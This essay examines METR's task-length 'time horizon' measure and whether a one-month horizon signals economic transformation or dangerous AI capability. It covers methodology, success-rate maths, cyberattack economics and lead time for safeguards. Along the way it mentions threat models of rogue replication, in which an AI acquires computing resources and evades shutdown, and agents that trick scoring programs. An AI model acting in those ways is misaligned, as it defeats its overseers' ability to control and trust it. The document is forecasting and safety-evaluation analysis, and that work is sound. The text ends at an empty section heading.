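# Long-task performance as a threshold for dangerous AI capabilities

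## What the claim says and how task length is measured

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish. Task length is the time a skilled person who is new to the task needs to complete it. METR researchers proposed the measure in March 2025 and used it to forecast when an AI might complete a single task that takes a person a month, which they counted as 167 working hours.

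Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in section 5 of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* why they chose one month. They wanted a concrete threshold for forecasting when AI could produce large economic value on its own, and when it could take catastrophic actions. They picked that length partly because of an earlier definition of general AI by the researcher Richard Ngo and partly because new employees take about a month to become useful. The whole claim rests on their statement that they "cannot rule out" that a system capable of month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, could transform society and might be able to cause catastrophic harm.

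That sentence is so weak that people who put the chance of transformation at 5% and at 95% could both agree with it. People who repeat the claim tend to keep the one-month figure and drop the hedge, and METR's own drafting may be partly to blame. In an earlier version of the paper, whose title lacked the word "Software", the authors wrote that it "intuitively seems" such a system would be transformative, but they later softened the sentence. A footnote in both versions limits the forecast to software and research tasks. An AI with a one-month horizon on those tasks might not match people at month-long tasks of other kinds, though the authors suspect it would be quite capable in general.

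One of the paper's main authors has since become more cautious still, calling speculation about months-long horizons "fraught" in a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026). He pointed out that all the test tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR has no tasks with back-and-forth between an AI and a person, so its data cannot show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone.

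### Three claims in one

The stronger claim, the one people actually argue about, bundles together three things that could be true or false separately:

- An AI that can do month-long tasks will transform the economy.
- An AI that can do month-long tasks will have dangerous capabilities.
- Success in roughly half of attempts is enough for both.

Kwa and colleagues use two phrases for economic impact in the same passage and define neither. They set out to forecast "large economic value" and end up with a system that could be "transformative", which is a much higher threshold. An AI that did a tenth of the world's programming would create large economic value but leave most people's work much as it was. Economic transformation means a change in output or work on the scale of the industrial revolution. By their account, even fairly short tasks can have economic value. The shortest of their tasks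 that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take a person about an hour, and the eight-hour tasks are valuable software projects.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, noticed the gap between the two bars when the best systems had horizons of about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing their own. Slow adoption could explain some of this, but Epoch AI put more weight on limits in what the systems could do. Either way, systems that could do tasks of a given length in a test were not doing most tasks of that length in the real world.

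"Catastrophic harm" covers several dangerous capabilities that have little in common. In their introduction, Kwa and colleagues mention an AI that develops chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by itself, and an AI that copies itself and adapts outside human control. The second is often called rogue replication, in which the system acquires and keeps the money and computers it needs to run, and evades shutdown. David Rein, a co-author, added cybersecurity and AI research in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. An AI might break into defended networks, and systems that do the work of AI researchers could speed up the arrival of all the other capabilities.

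A month-long horizon describes an AI that completes a project alone. An AI with a much shorter horizon may still help a person develop a weapon, since the person can manage the project and ask for help one step at a time. Evaluators call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it.

Task length matters for policy because many AI developers have committed to tying their safeguards to measured abilities. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say they will need to strengthen protections or reassess the risk. If the claim about a month were right, a time horizon would be a convenient threshold.

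The 50% success rate is mainly a statistical convenience, because a test gives the most information about a system's ability at that point. Whether a system also becomes useful or dangerous at that point is a separate question. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, according to METR's January note, while an attacker who can retry without consequence might accept a success rate far below 50%.

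### Tasks, people and machines

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, and METR wrote them to measure very old models. Ninety-seven come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and run from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are problems in machine learning research engineering, each set at eight hours.

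A task at the bottom of the range, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute. A data conversion task takes 56 minutes. The person uses example files to work out the rules that turn one format into another, then writes a Python script that applies them. One of the eight-hour tasks starts with a working program that tests trading strategies on past data. The person has to make it about thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, without breaking any of its functions.

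Almost all of this is software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Rein gave AXRP three reasons: the dangers that most concern METR depend on skills in those fields, AI developers concentrate on them, and a computer can check the answers. But tasks that a program can score tend to have clear goals and a setting that doesn't change. Real work often involves vague goals, changing conditions, other people and slow feedback, which METR calls "messiness".

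To measure how long each task takes, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few very slow people would dominate an ordinary average. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had no usable human time, so they estimated one.

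People also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR reasoned that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, such as giving up, so it left failed attempts out of its time estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the measured horizons by 28 to 47%.

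The people who were timed were also new to the work, which greatly affects the measured length of a task. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real issues from one of METR's code repositories and gave them both to the staff who maintained it and to outside contractors. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. On the issues that could be compared, contractors were roughly five to 18 times slower, and the AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A month-long task, in METR's sense, is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer a month, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

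The time a task takes a human may not capture how hard it is. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out to Rein that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a certain kind of differential equation, for people who can do it. The equation is in some sense harder, but the times don't reflect that. Rein answered that METR wants to take expertise out of the measure. AI systems could already solve olympiad mathematics problems but still failed at errands. With expertise set aside, human time might come closer to measuring how many steps a system can string together, though Rein called this speculative. Task length as METR measures it could therefore be a poor guide to a danger that depends mostly on rare knowledge.

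To test a model, METR turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop, so that it can act, see the result and act again. In the 2025 paper, each agent tried each task about eight times; METR now uses six attempts. METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a sliding score, it sets the pass mark at a level meant to represent human performance. Staff also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary.

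### From success rates to a time horizon

An agent tends to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, with a muddle in between. METR draws a smooth curve through the muddle:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task, and *t* is the time the task takes a human. METR fits the other two values, *h* and *β*, to the agent's record of successes and failures. The time horizon is *h*, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon.

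Because the model uses logarithms, the increase in difficulty between two tasks depends on the ratio of their lengths, so going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from 20 hours to 40. METR had some evidence for this assumption, since a straight line in the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in average success rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI barely rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, then rose roughly as METR assumes. It therefore rose far less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

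A worked example shows what the curve implies for a month of work. The same algebra is easier to do with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was between a quarter and a sixth of its 50% horizon. If the ratio is a fifth, the odds of success at *t* = *h*/5 are 4 to 1, so 5 to the power *β* equals 4, and *β* is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86.

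The best models had a horizon of roughly 40 hours in November 2026, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported the figure as about a working week. For a system with this horizon and a month-long task, *h*/*t* is 40/167, or 0.24. Raising that to the power 0.86 gives odds of 0.29, or about a 23% chance of success. If the ratio between the two horizons were four or six instead of five, the chance would be 19% or 25%, respectively.

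The one-month threshold is therefore one point in a gradual increase in reliability. On paper, a system with less than a quarter of the required horizon already has nearly a one-in-four chance of completing a month-long task. A system that reaches the threshold would still fail at some much shorter tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 33 hours, and it would fail around 7% of eight-hour tasks.

The 23% comes from extending the curve beyond METR's data, since the longest task in the 2025 paper took 30 hours. The single number *β* also has to describe the whole curve. METR warned in its January note that if a model gets better at tasks it seldom completes, its calculated 80% horizon can go down, which is plainly an artefact. Small corrections to the method also change the result. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its fitting procedure that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up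 to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce the 40 hours to 32 and the 23% to about 19%.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length could mean that the AI can do half the tasks of that length, or that it does each of them half the time. The truth is somewhere in between, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results and explanations. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. Trying again helps with the last group but not with the tasks the AI always fails. Anyone who argues that a 50% success rate is good enough because an AI can make many attempts has to say which kind of failure they mean.

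### Two misreadings

Many people who see METR's chart of time horizons don't know how METR makes it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's observation that readers often misinterpret the chart. Two mistakes matter most for the claim about a month.

The hours in a 40-hour horizon are the time a person would need for a task, used as a measure of its difficulty. The most common misreading is that they show how long the AI can run unattended. METR explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer steps, often writing in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. A task that takes a person a month might take an AI a few days or less. An agent can also spend a week on something a competent person would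 finish in a morning, but this doesn't make its horizon any longer.

It is also a mistake to add up the lengths of separate tasks. An AI that solves a thousand mathematics problems that each take a person one hour has still only done one-hour tasks. METR requires a task to be one connected piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts and hand out to a crowd. Searching ten million words for one sentence doesn't qualify, however long it would take one reader. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

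This excludes much work that is large in volume but made up of short tasks. An AI that answers a million customer enquiries, or writes a million fraudulent emails, may do more for the economy or more harm than most month-long projects, but by METR's measure its task is only a few minutes long.

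## The view that month-long tasks mark both economic change and danger

The case for a one-month threshold starts with a blog post by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) argued that this yes-or-no label becomes less useful as AI gets closer to meeting it, and he proposed comparing AI systems with people who have a deadline. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task and the AI has no time limit.

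| Experts' time | Work at which the AI would have to beat them |
|---|---|
| One second | Trivia, recognizing objects, basic physical intuition |
| One minute | Questions about a short text, common-sense reasoning, looking up facts |
| One hour | Exams, short articles, most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing a patient |
| One day | Negotiating a deal, building a new app, running an experiment |
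| One month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, mastering a new field, making a scientific discovery |
| One year | Nearly everything |

Ngo had a few intuitions about why longer tasks are harder for AI. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for people. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from anything it saw in training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, which leaves developers with less data.

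Ngo classed startups and operating systems as month-long tasks without giving data on how long they take, and a one-month AGI beats experts at them by definition. His classification was a guess about how valuable work divides up, based on the idea that a person can found a company or discover something in a month but not in an hour. He also thought the scale more or less ends at a year, because people can almost always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require the whole picture.

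Ngo didn't claim that a one-month AGI would be dangerous, and his predictions for the end of 2025 imply that an early form of one dangerous capability would appear well before AI systems could do month-long tasks. He expected AI systems to pass the tests of autonomous replication that existed when he wrote, though they wouldn't be able to escape from secure servers. He also expected that the best people would still be better at sticking to a plan for several days.

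### METR's two reasons

Kwa and colleagues cite Ngo's one-month AGI as a reason for choosing a one-month horizon, but their threshold is much easier to reach. An AI with a one-month horizon completes software and research tasks of that length half the time, to a set pass mark. Ngo's one-month AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of mental work. In their footnote about software tasks, Kwa and colleagues use past correlations between different areas of AI performance to address the difference in subject matter, but they don't address the difference in standard there.

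Their other reason is that new employees take about a month to become useful. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn what a new hire learns, and then do work that depends on knowing the organization. Kwa and colleagues call this knowledge "context". Experienced staff use it, but it isn't in the instructions and most outside experts don't have it. For example, the maintainer of a software package can guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, and knows whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

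Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made an early version of this argument while estimating how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) defined this as AI that would cause a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. She was most uncertain about the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience a system needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Systems trained with short horizons could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid human work, such as customer service calls and routine coding. But a single model that transformed the economy would probably have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person does, and training it to do that might require horizons of months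 or years.

Cotra therefore distinguished large economic value from transformation, but METR's paragraph on the one-month threshold does not. Their horizons also differ, since hers describes how a system learns during training and METR's describes which tasks it can finish once trained.

Another forerunner that METR cites is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith used deadlines to specify the feats a computer would have to match, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. He didn't use the deadlines to predict economic change or danger.

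### Would a month-long task show that an AI can settle into a job?

Finishing a month-long task would only partly show that an AI can learn a new job. METR times people who are new to the work, so such a task could include days of reading unfamiliar code, and an AI that finished it would have shown it can absorb a lot of written material. New employees have to do that too, but much of what they learn isn't written down. They ask colleagues, get corrected, and find out which official priorities people actually care about. METR designed its tasks to need little context, and they give the AI no colleagues to ask.

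The experiment on METR's own code repository hints at how one of the two abilities can exist without the other. The outside contractors were slow because they didn't know the tools, while the AI systems, all from 2024, knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. Writing simple comments across ten files took maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the AI systems failed at it in about 30 attempts.

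AI agents were also poor at seeking out information they lacked. Kwa and colleagues describe a task with an unfamiliar interface, where the instructions mentioned a guide in a local file. The agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the guide only after getting an error, a habit that would make a new employee slow to learn the job.

The onboarding argument is a reason to look at horizons of around a month, but it doesn't single out 167 hours. Someone who spends a month learning the job and another month on a project has done two months of connected work, because the project depends on remembering the first month. If onboarding takes a month, an AI with a one-month horizon gets only as far as the first useful day, and does so half the time. According to the footnote on onboarding, it takes from a few weeks to more than a year, and employees often start producing value midway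 through, so a month could be too long or too short. A company might also shorten onboarding for an AI by writing down far more than it would for a person.

### One set of skills

Long tasks are linked to danger through the skills they require. According to METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. If so, a system with a one-month horizon differs from one with a one-hour horizon mainly in how well it plans, corrects its mistakes, finds missing information and uses tools.

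A simple model shows why repairing mistakes matters so much. Suppose that for each hour of human work in a task, an AI has the same chance *e* of making a mistake it can't recover from. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is then

$$p = (1-e)^t$$

To finish a 40-hour task half the time, an AI needs an hourly chance of making an unrecovered mistake, *e*, of about 1.7%. For a 167-hour task, *e* has to fall to about 0.4%. To go from week-long to month-long tasks, the AI therefore has to cut its rate of unrecovered mistakes to about a quarter, either by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. This model is too simple, though. It implies that a system's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but the measured figure is between a quarter and a sixth, so some tasks must be hard for reasons other than their length.

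Kwa and colleagues found direct evidence that AI systems got better at recovering from mistakes. They read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a 2024 model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only two. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo never got past a misplaced backslash, while a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet botched several edits to a file and then successfully rewrote the whole file. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with a quarter for GPT-4, possibly because the tasks it still failed were harder.

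People who hold the view then point out that dangerous work needs the same skills. An intruder in a company's network has to map it, notice when an attack has failed, try another and remember what each machine gives access to. An AI running outside human control has to pay for its computers and find new ones when a provider closes its account. An AI doing research has to notice when a result looks wrong and find the bug. METR's (2024) example protocol for testing models had already focused on systems that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish on their own. Employers also want AI that can work independently, so the ability to do valuable projects and the ability to do harmful ones should increase together.

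Some of METR's results fit this view. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks on which newer models had pulled well ahead of GPT-4 included machine learning, reverse-engineering compiled programs and hacking puzzles. Different models also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, as one would expect if a common kind of ability were improving. However, this evidence is all about software, and Kwa and colleagues expect time horizons to differ in fields such as computational biology, which is close to the skills that matter for biological weapons.

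### Why length might stop mattering

Reliability increases gradually with the horizon, so a month is a threshold only if something else changes at about that length. The best candidate is that long projects can be broken up into shorter tasks.

Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that longer projects are easier to divide among workers. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour project is a little easier to divide, but its parts keep affecting each other. A month-long project often benefits from being split up, and a project that takes years of work almost always has to be. If this pattern continues as projects get larger, AI systems that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could take on software projects of any size, with some systems managing the work of the rest.

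Cotra thinks dividing up long projects probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than people do.

Cotra's condition is stricter than METR's because it includes the word "consistently". If that means four times out of five, the system needs an 80% horizon of 80 hours. At METR's usual ratio between the two horizons, its 50% horizon would be 320 to 480 hours, or two to three months of work. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, there may not be many true month-long tasks to test. Cotra wonders whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down once it reaches several weeks.

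### What the argument assumes

**Shared skills.** METR argues for this premise and has some evidence for it, at least in software. An engineer commenting on Ngo's post raised one of the better objections. The engineer had spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar, a laser-based sensor, would behave, and in the process developed concepts that made it possible to answer new design questions almost instantly. Summarizing a 10,000-page book also takes a person a month, but it doesn't require inventing such concepts, so an AI might be able to do it long before it could do the lidar work. Ngo agreed that AI systems won't become capable of all month-long tasks at once, but he expected these capabilities to arrive closer together than people would otherwise think. For the view to hold, that weaker claim must be true across fields as well as within them.

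METR's paper assumes, without arguing for it, that an AI capable of month-long tasks would face no separate bottleneck. An AI could be very good at long projects and still lack a laboratory, money or a piece of rare knowledge, or face people trying to stop it. In METR's tasks, very little changes unless the agent changes it and no other agent competes with it, whereas a defended network can change independently of the agent and has defenders working against it.

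The view also assumes that economically valuable uses and dangerous ones need similar reliability, an assumption that rests entirely on the phrase "even at 50% reliability". Few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, whereas defenders may lock an intruder out after one. Employers and attackers can tolerate such different failure rates that there is no obvious reason for both to need 50% reliability.

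### Who holds the view, and how strongly

METR comes closest to holding this view as an organization, and it has used time horizons in judging whether particular models are safe. But its statements vary in strength. The paper's wording is only "cannot rule out". In the blog post, METR wrote more firmly that AI systems able to carry out month-long projects on their own "would come with enormous stakes", in both benefits and risks. In August 2025 it described a more specific way this could happen, in which AI agents match human researchers on months-long projects and speed up AI research. It noted that some economic models predict this could compress many years of progress into months. The January note shows that the paper's main author is now warier than any of these statements.

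Ngo made the economic half of the argument and said the value of his framework was an empirical question. Cotra takes long horizons very seriously, but she focuses on whether AI systems that can do a few weeks' work can be organized into teams.

Daniel Kokotajlo also thought task length mattered a great deal, but he suggested a turning point much earlier than a month. Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, replied to Ngo that the critical length might be around 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. His standard was tougher than METR's because he meant AI that could do nearly all intellectual tasks of that length. He thought that AI would by then be automating huge portions of AI research and would soon be able to do longer tasks.

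Kwa and colleagues make a similar concession in an appendix to METR's own paper. They think AI will probably automate a substantial part of AI research and development once the best systems have horizons of tens of hours, which would also make a system with a one-month horizon arrive sooner. If they are right, at least one dangerous capability will arrive before any system reaches that threshold.

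## The view that danger comes before long-task ability

AI research may not be the only area in which AI becomes dangerous before it can do month-long tasks. People who think a one-month threshold would be too late a warning make four main arguments: an attacker may need only one success, a model can help a person who does the long task, short tasks can add up to a long operation, and safeguards take time to build. Few of them are replying to METR, and some of the arguments come from METR itself. These people also disagree, often without saying so, about whether danger would come before economic change.

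### One success may be enough

Criminals already expect most of their attacks to fail. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants money, lacks skilled staff and doesn't care which victim pays. An agent that fails against nearly all of several thousand targets can still make this attacker a profit. Careful break-ins used to take so much expert time that attackers saved them for valuable targets such as Equifax, a credit-reporting company whose data took months of effort to steal. An agent that does similar work cheaply, even if badly, makes small firms and neglected software worth attacking too.

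Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, thinks evaluators should report how much a success costs as well as how often it happens. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a leading model solved a challenge involving misused encryption in only 1.7% of runs, but each success cost about $224 on average. Irregular would treat such a challenge as practically solved. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* points out that an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked, which makes hacking better suited to repeated attempts than a task like writing a business plan, where there is no such signal.

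Legitimate users often can't tolerate failures. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives the example of a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024. Defenders have to keep their systems running, so they need reliability more than attackers do. If this difference matters most, AI will be good enough for cheap attacks on weak targets before it is good enough for much ordinary work, and well before it has a one-month horizon.

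The best reply is that failed attempts can expose the attacker. Irregular limits its own argument for this reason. When a skilled group attacks one live system, a failure can alert the defenders, prompt them to strengthen the system, or permanently close that route. Lohn adds that more attempts give defenders more chances to trace an attack to its source and disrupt the attacker's equipment. Intruders who want to stay in a network may also have to succeed many times, because the defenders keep removing them.

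Lohn uses a thought experiment to show how much the outcome depends on which weaknesses each side knows about. Suppose a defending AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while a less capable attacking AI finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker can succeed with just one weakness that the defender missed. But if the defending AI finds everything the attacking AI finds and more, the attacker needs an equally capable system to succeed.

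The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave both sides evidence. SC Media reported that most of the AI agents' roughly 17,000 actions achieved nothing, and that Hugging Face's own AI-assisted detection picked up the first signals. The agents still got in, although their failures left a trail.

Other dangers require much more reliability. In its 2024 protocol, METR considered whether an AI that can do a task 10% of the time is already risky. It accepted that a single success in many parallel attempts might be what matters for building a biological weapon. But most of its tasks were routine steps in rogue replication, which would require an AI to complete dozens of them in a row reliably. An AI that completes each task 90% of the time would fail a sequence of 24 more than nine times in ten if it couldn't retry.

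So the argument works best for mass crime, which falls short of catastrophe. A thousand small ransom payments would do a lot of damage without threatening society. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to use poorly maintained components to get into more important systems. How far the argument applies to catastrophic harm depends on whether they can.

### Helping a person do the long task

A model with a short time horizon can still provide dangerous uplift, because the person it helps does the long task. METR's 2024 protocol says its tests would miss a model whose advice or technical insights enabled many more people to create an engineered pandemic, or an extraordinarily persuasive model that was poor at using computers. METR again left misuse and biological weapons out of its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

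AI developers have acted as though advice from AI might become dangerous before models can do long tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), several developers added safeguards against chemical and biological misuse when the best models had time horizons of a little over two hours. They did so as a precaution, which shows that they were worried about the danger but not that it had arrived.

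But someone who gets advice from a model still has to get materials, do the work and tell good advice from bad, and the novices who need the most help are the least able to spot a wrong answer. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) looked at models as assistants to hackers. The models complied with most requests, but their answers to realistic questions were only moderately accurate. The study rated this use a moderate risk, partly because it gave attackers little practical advantage. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the finding about accuracy is probably out of date. The point about practical advantage holds up better, because advice helps only when missing knowledge is the obstacle, and a would-be attacker with no laboratory gains little from even a perfect protocol.

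The same kind of help is useful to honest people, so this argument implies that economic value will arrive early too. Better advice makes millions of workers somewhat more productive, but it may take years for this to transform the economy. Helping just one more person become able to start a pandemic could lead to a catastrophe much sooner. If the argument is right, danger could arrive after large economic value but before economic transformation.

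### Turning short tasks into a long operation

One example of a month-long task in METR's 2024 protocol is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm to exploit it and turn the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one person's control. An AI working alone would need a long horizon to do all this reliably. A person could instead assign the search, the worm and the control software to different agents and then combine their work.

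An attacker can also use many agents without dividing a task among them, by having each one carry out a short attack on a different target. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many companies have planned their security around a shortage of skilled attackers, and that AI removes this limit. Lohn imagines an attacker who wants to cause havoc in one area and attacks the police station, the dam, the electric grid and the fire department at the same time, needing only one of the attacks to work.

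A single operation is harder to divide. Lohn notes that the stages of an attack often depend on each other and may recur several times. For example, an intruder studies a network before getting in, then has to study it again from inside. Any stage that stays slow delays the whole campaign.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much dividing the work helps. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of models, teams and tasks, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. On a financial analysis test, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step limits the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent can see everything it has done, while team members have to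 summarize what they know in messages, which loses some of the information. Agents working independently also amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work.

These results count against the idea that enough short-task agents can do any long task, but they don't rule out long operations by teams. Kim and colleagues held the total computing budget fixed, whereas an attacker with stolen computers might be willing to waste some computing power. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the efficiency of unstructured teams didn't rise steadily with their size, and that giving a team more structure could help limit coordination overhead. A person who divides the work well may avoid many of these losses, but that person is then providing much of the ability that a one-month horizon is meant to measure, and only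 a limited number of people can run a complex attack.

Companies can divide work too. If short-task agents can be organized into long projects, they will produce both economic value and danger earlier than their horizons suggest. This argument therefore makes the one-month threshold look too high for both, but gives little reason to expect one before the other. Mass attacks are an exception because the attacker doesn't have to fit the pieces together afterwards.

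### Safeguards need lead time

The argument from lead time works even if nothing dangerous happens before AI systems can do month-long tasks. A threshold is useful only if developers have time to act on it. If time horizons grow exponentially, the horizon at which the alarm should sound is

$$h_{\text{alarm}} = h_{\text{danger}} \times 2^{-L/D}$$

where *L* is the time needed to build safeguards and *D* is the time it takes horizons to double. Suppose that danger begins at 167 hours and safeguards take a year. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considered doubling times of seven months and four months. The alarm should then sound at about 51 hours on the slower trend and 21 hours on the faster one. The best models had a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, so on the faster trend the alarm is already late.

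Measurement error delays the alarm further. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the top of METR's 95% confidence interval was about twice the central estimate. To allow for an error that large, an evaluator would halve both alarm levels, and the best models would then exceed both.

METR's practice implies that it accepts this argument. Its 2024 protocol gave a "very conservative" bound of one hour, measured with an earlier version of its horizon score. METR thought that a model scoring below that bound was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if scaled up by a factor of four. In the 2025 assessment, METR judged both the model it had tested and the systems OpenAI might build over the following six months.

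A model can also become more dangerous after a developer has tested it. The Princeton researchers improved an agent's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% with about $36 of computing. A developer who measures the original agent and sets the threshold at the dangerous level leaves no margin for such improvements.

Early alarms have drawbacks, though. In 2024 METR said it was trying not to be overly conservative. It expected that the right response to an early alarm would often be to pause and build better tests, instead of adding expensive protections against a risk that might not exist. METR also worried that developers under pressure could design the new tests to get the answer they wanted. That pressure will probably grow if alarms keep sounding years before any harm.

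The alarm would have to come before both economic change and danger even if the two arrived on the same day, so the need for lead time is not evidence of which comes first.

### Which comes first, economic change or danger?

Kokotajlo made the general case for danger coming first in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He distinguished two effects of better AI, faster economic growth and a "point of no return" after which people can do little to reduce the risk from AI. Each appears some time after AI gains the abilities it requires. Anyone who expects both effects to arrive together has to show that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the two delays are similar.

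Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect the economic effects to take longer. Speeding up the world economy may require new factories and AI cheap enough to replace workers. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it might still be worth the money to a political faction that wanted power. People could also do irreversible damage with weaker AI. He pointed out that European empires had taken over much of the world by 1700, while world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warned against relying too heavily on that comparison, and said the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

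Kokotajlo's argument also challenges the idea that dangerous and valuable work need the same skills. If the important skills all arrive together, he thinks AI could become extremely powerful before its effects show up in economic growth. If they arrive separately, there is no particular reason for economic change and danger to coincide.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects economic growth to give more warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Kokotajlo answered that a four-year doubling could happen after the point of no return, so the prediction could come true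 without giving useful warning.

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, contrasts two possible paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until AI research suddenly speeds up, and extremely capable systems appear in a world much like today's. In a "turbocharged economy", AI that can do longer and longer tasks changes many industries first. Forethought doesn't think the case for focusing on the silent path is very strong, because current systems already seem close to being able to change a lot. It also thinks that which changes come first is partly a matter of choice, since people could deliberately speed up useful applications that would help them handle more dangerous systems later. On the silent path, economic statistics would give almost no warning, so people would have to rely on tests of the AI systems themselves.

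## The view that benchmark task length overstates both

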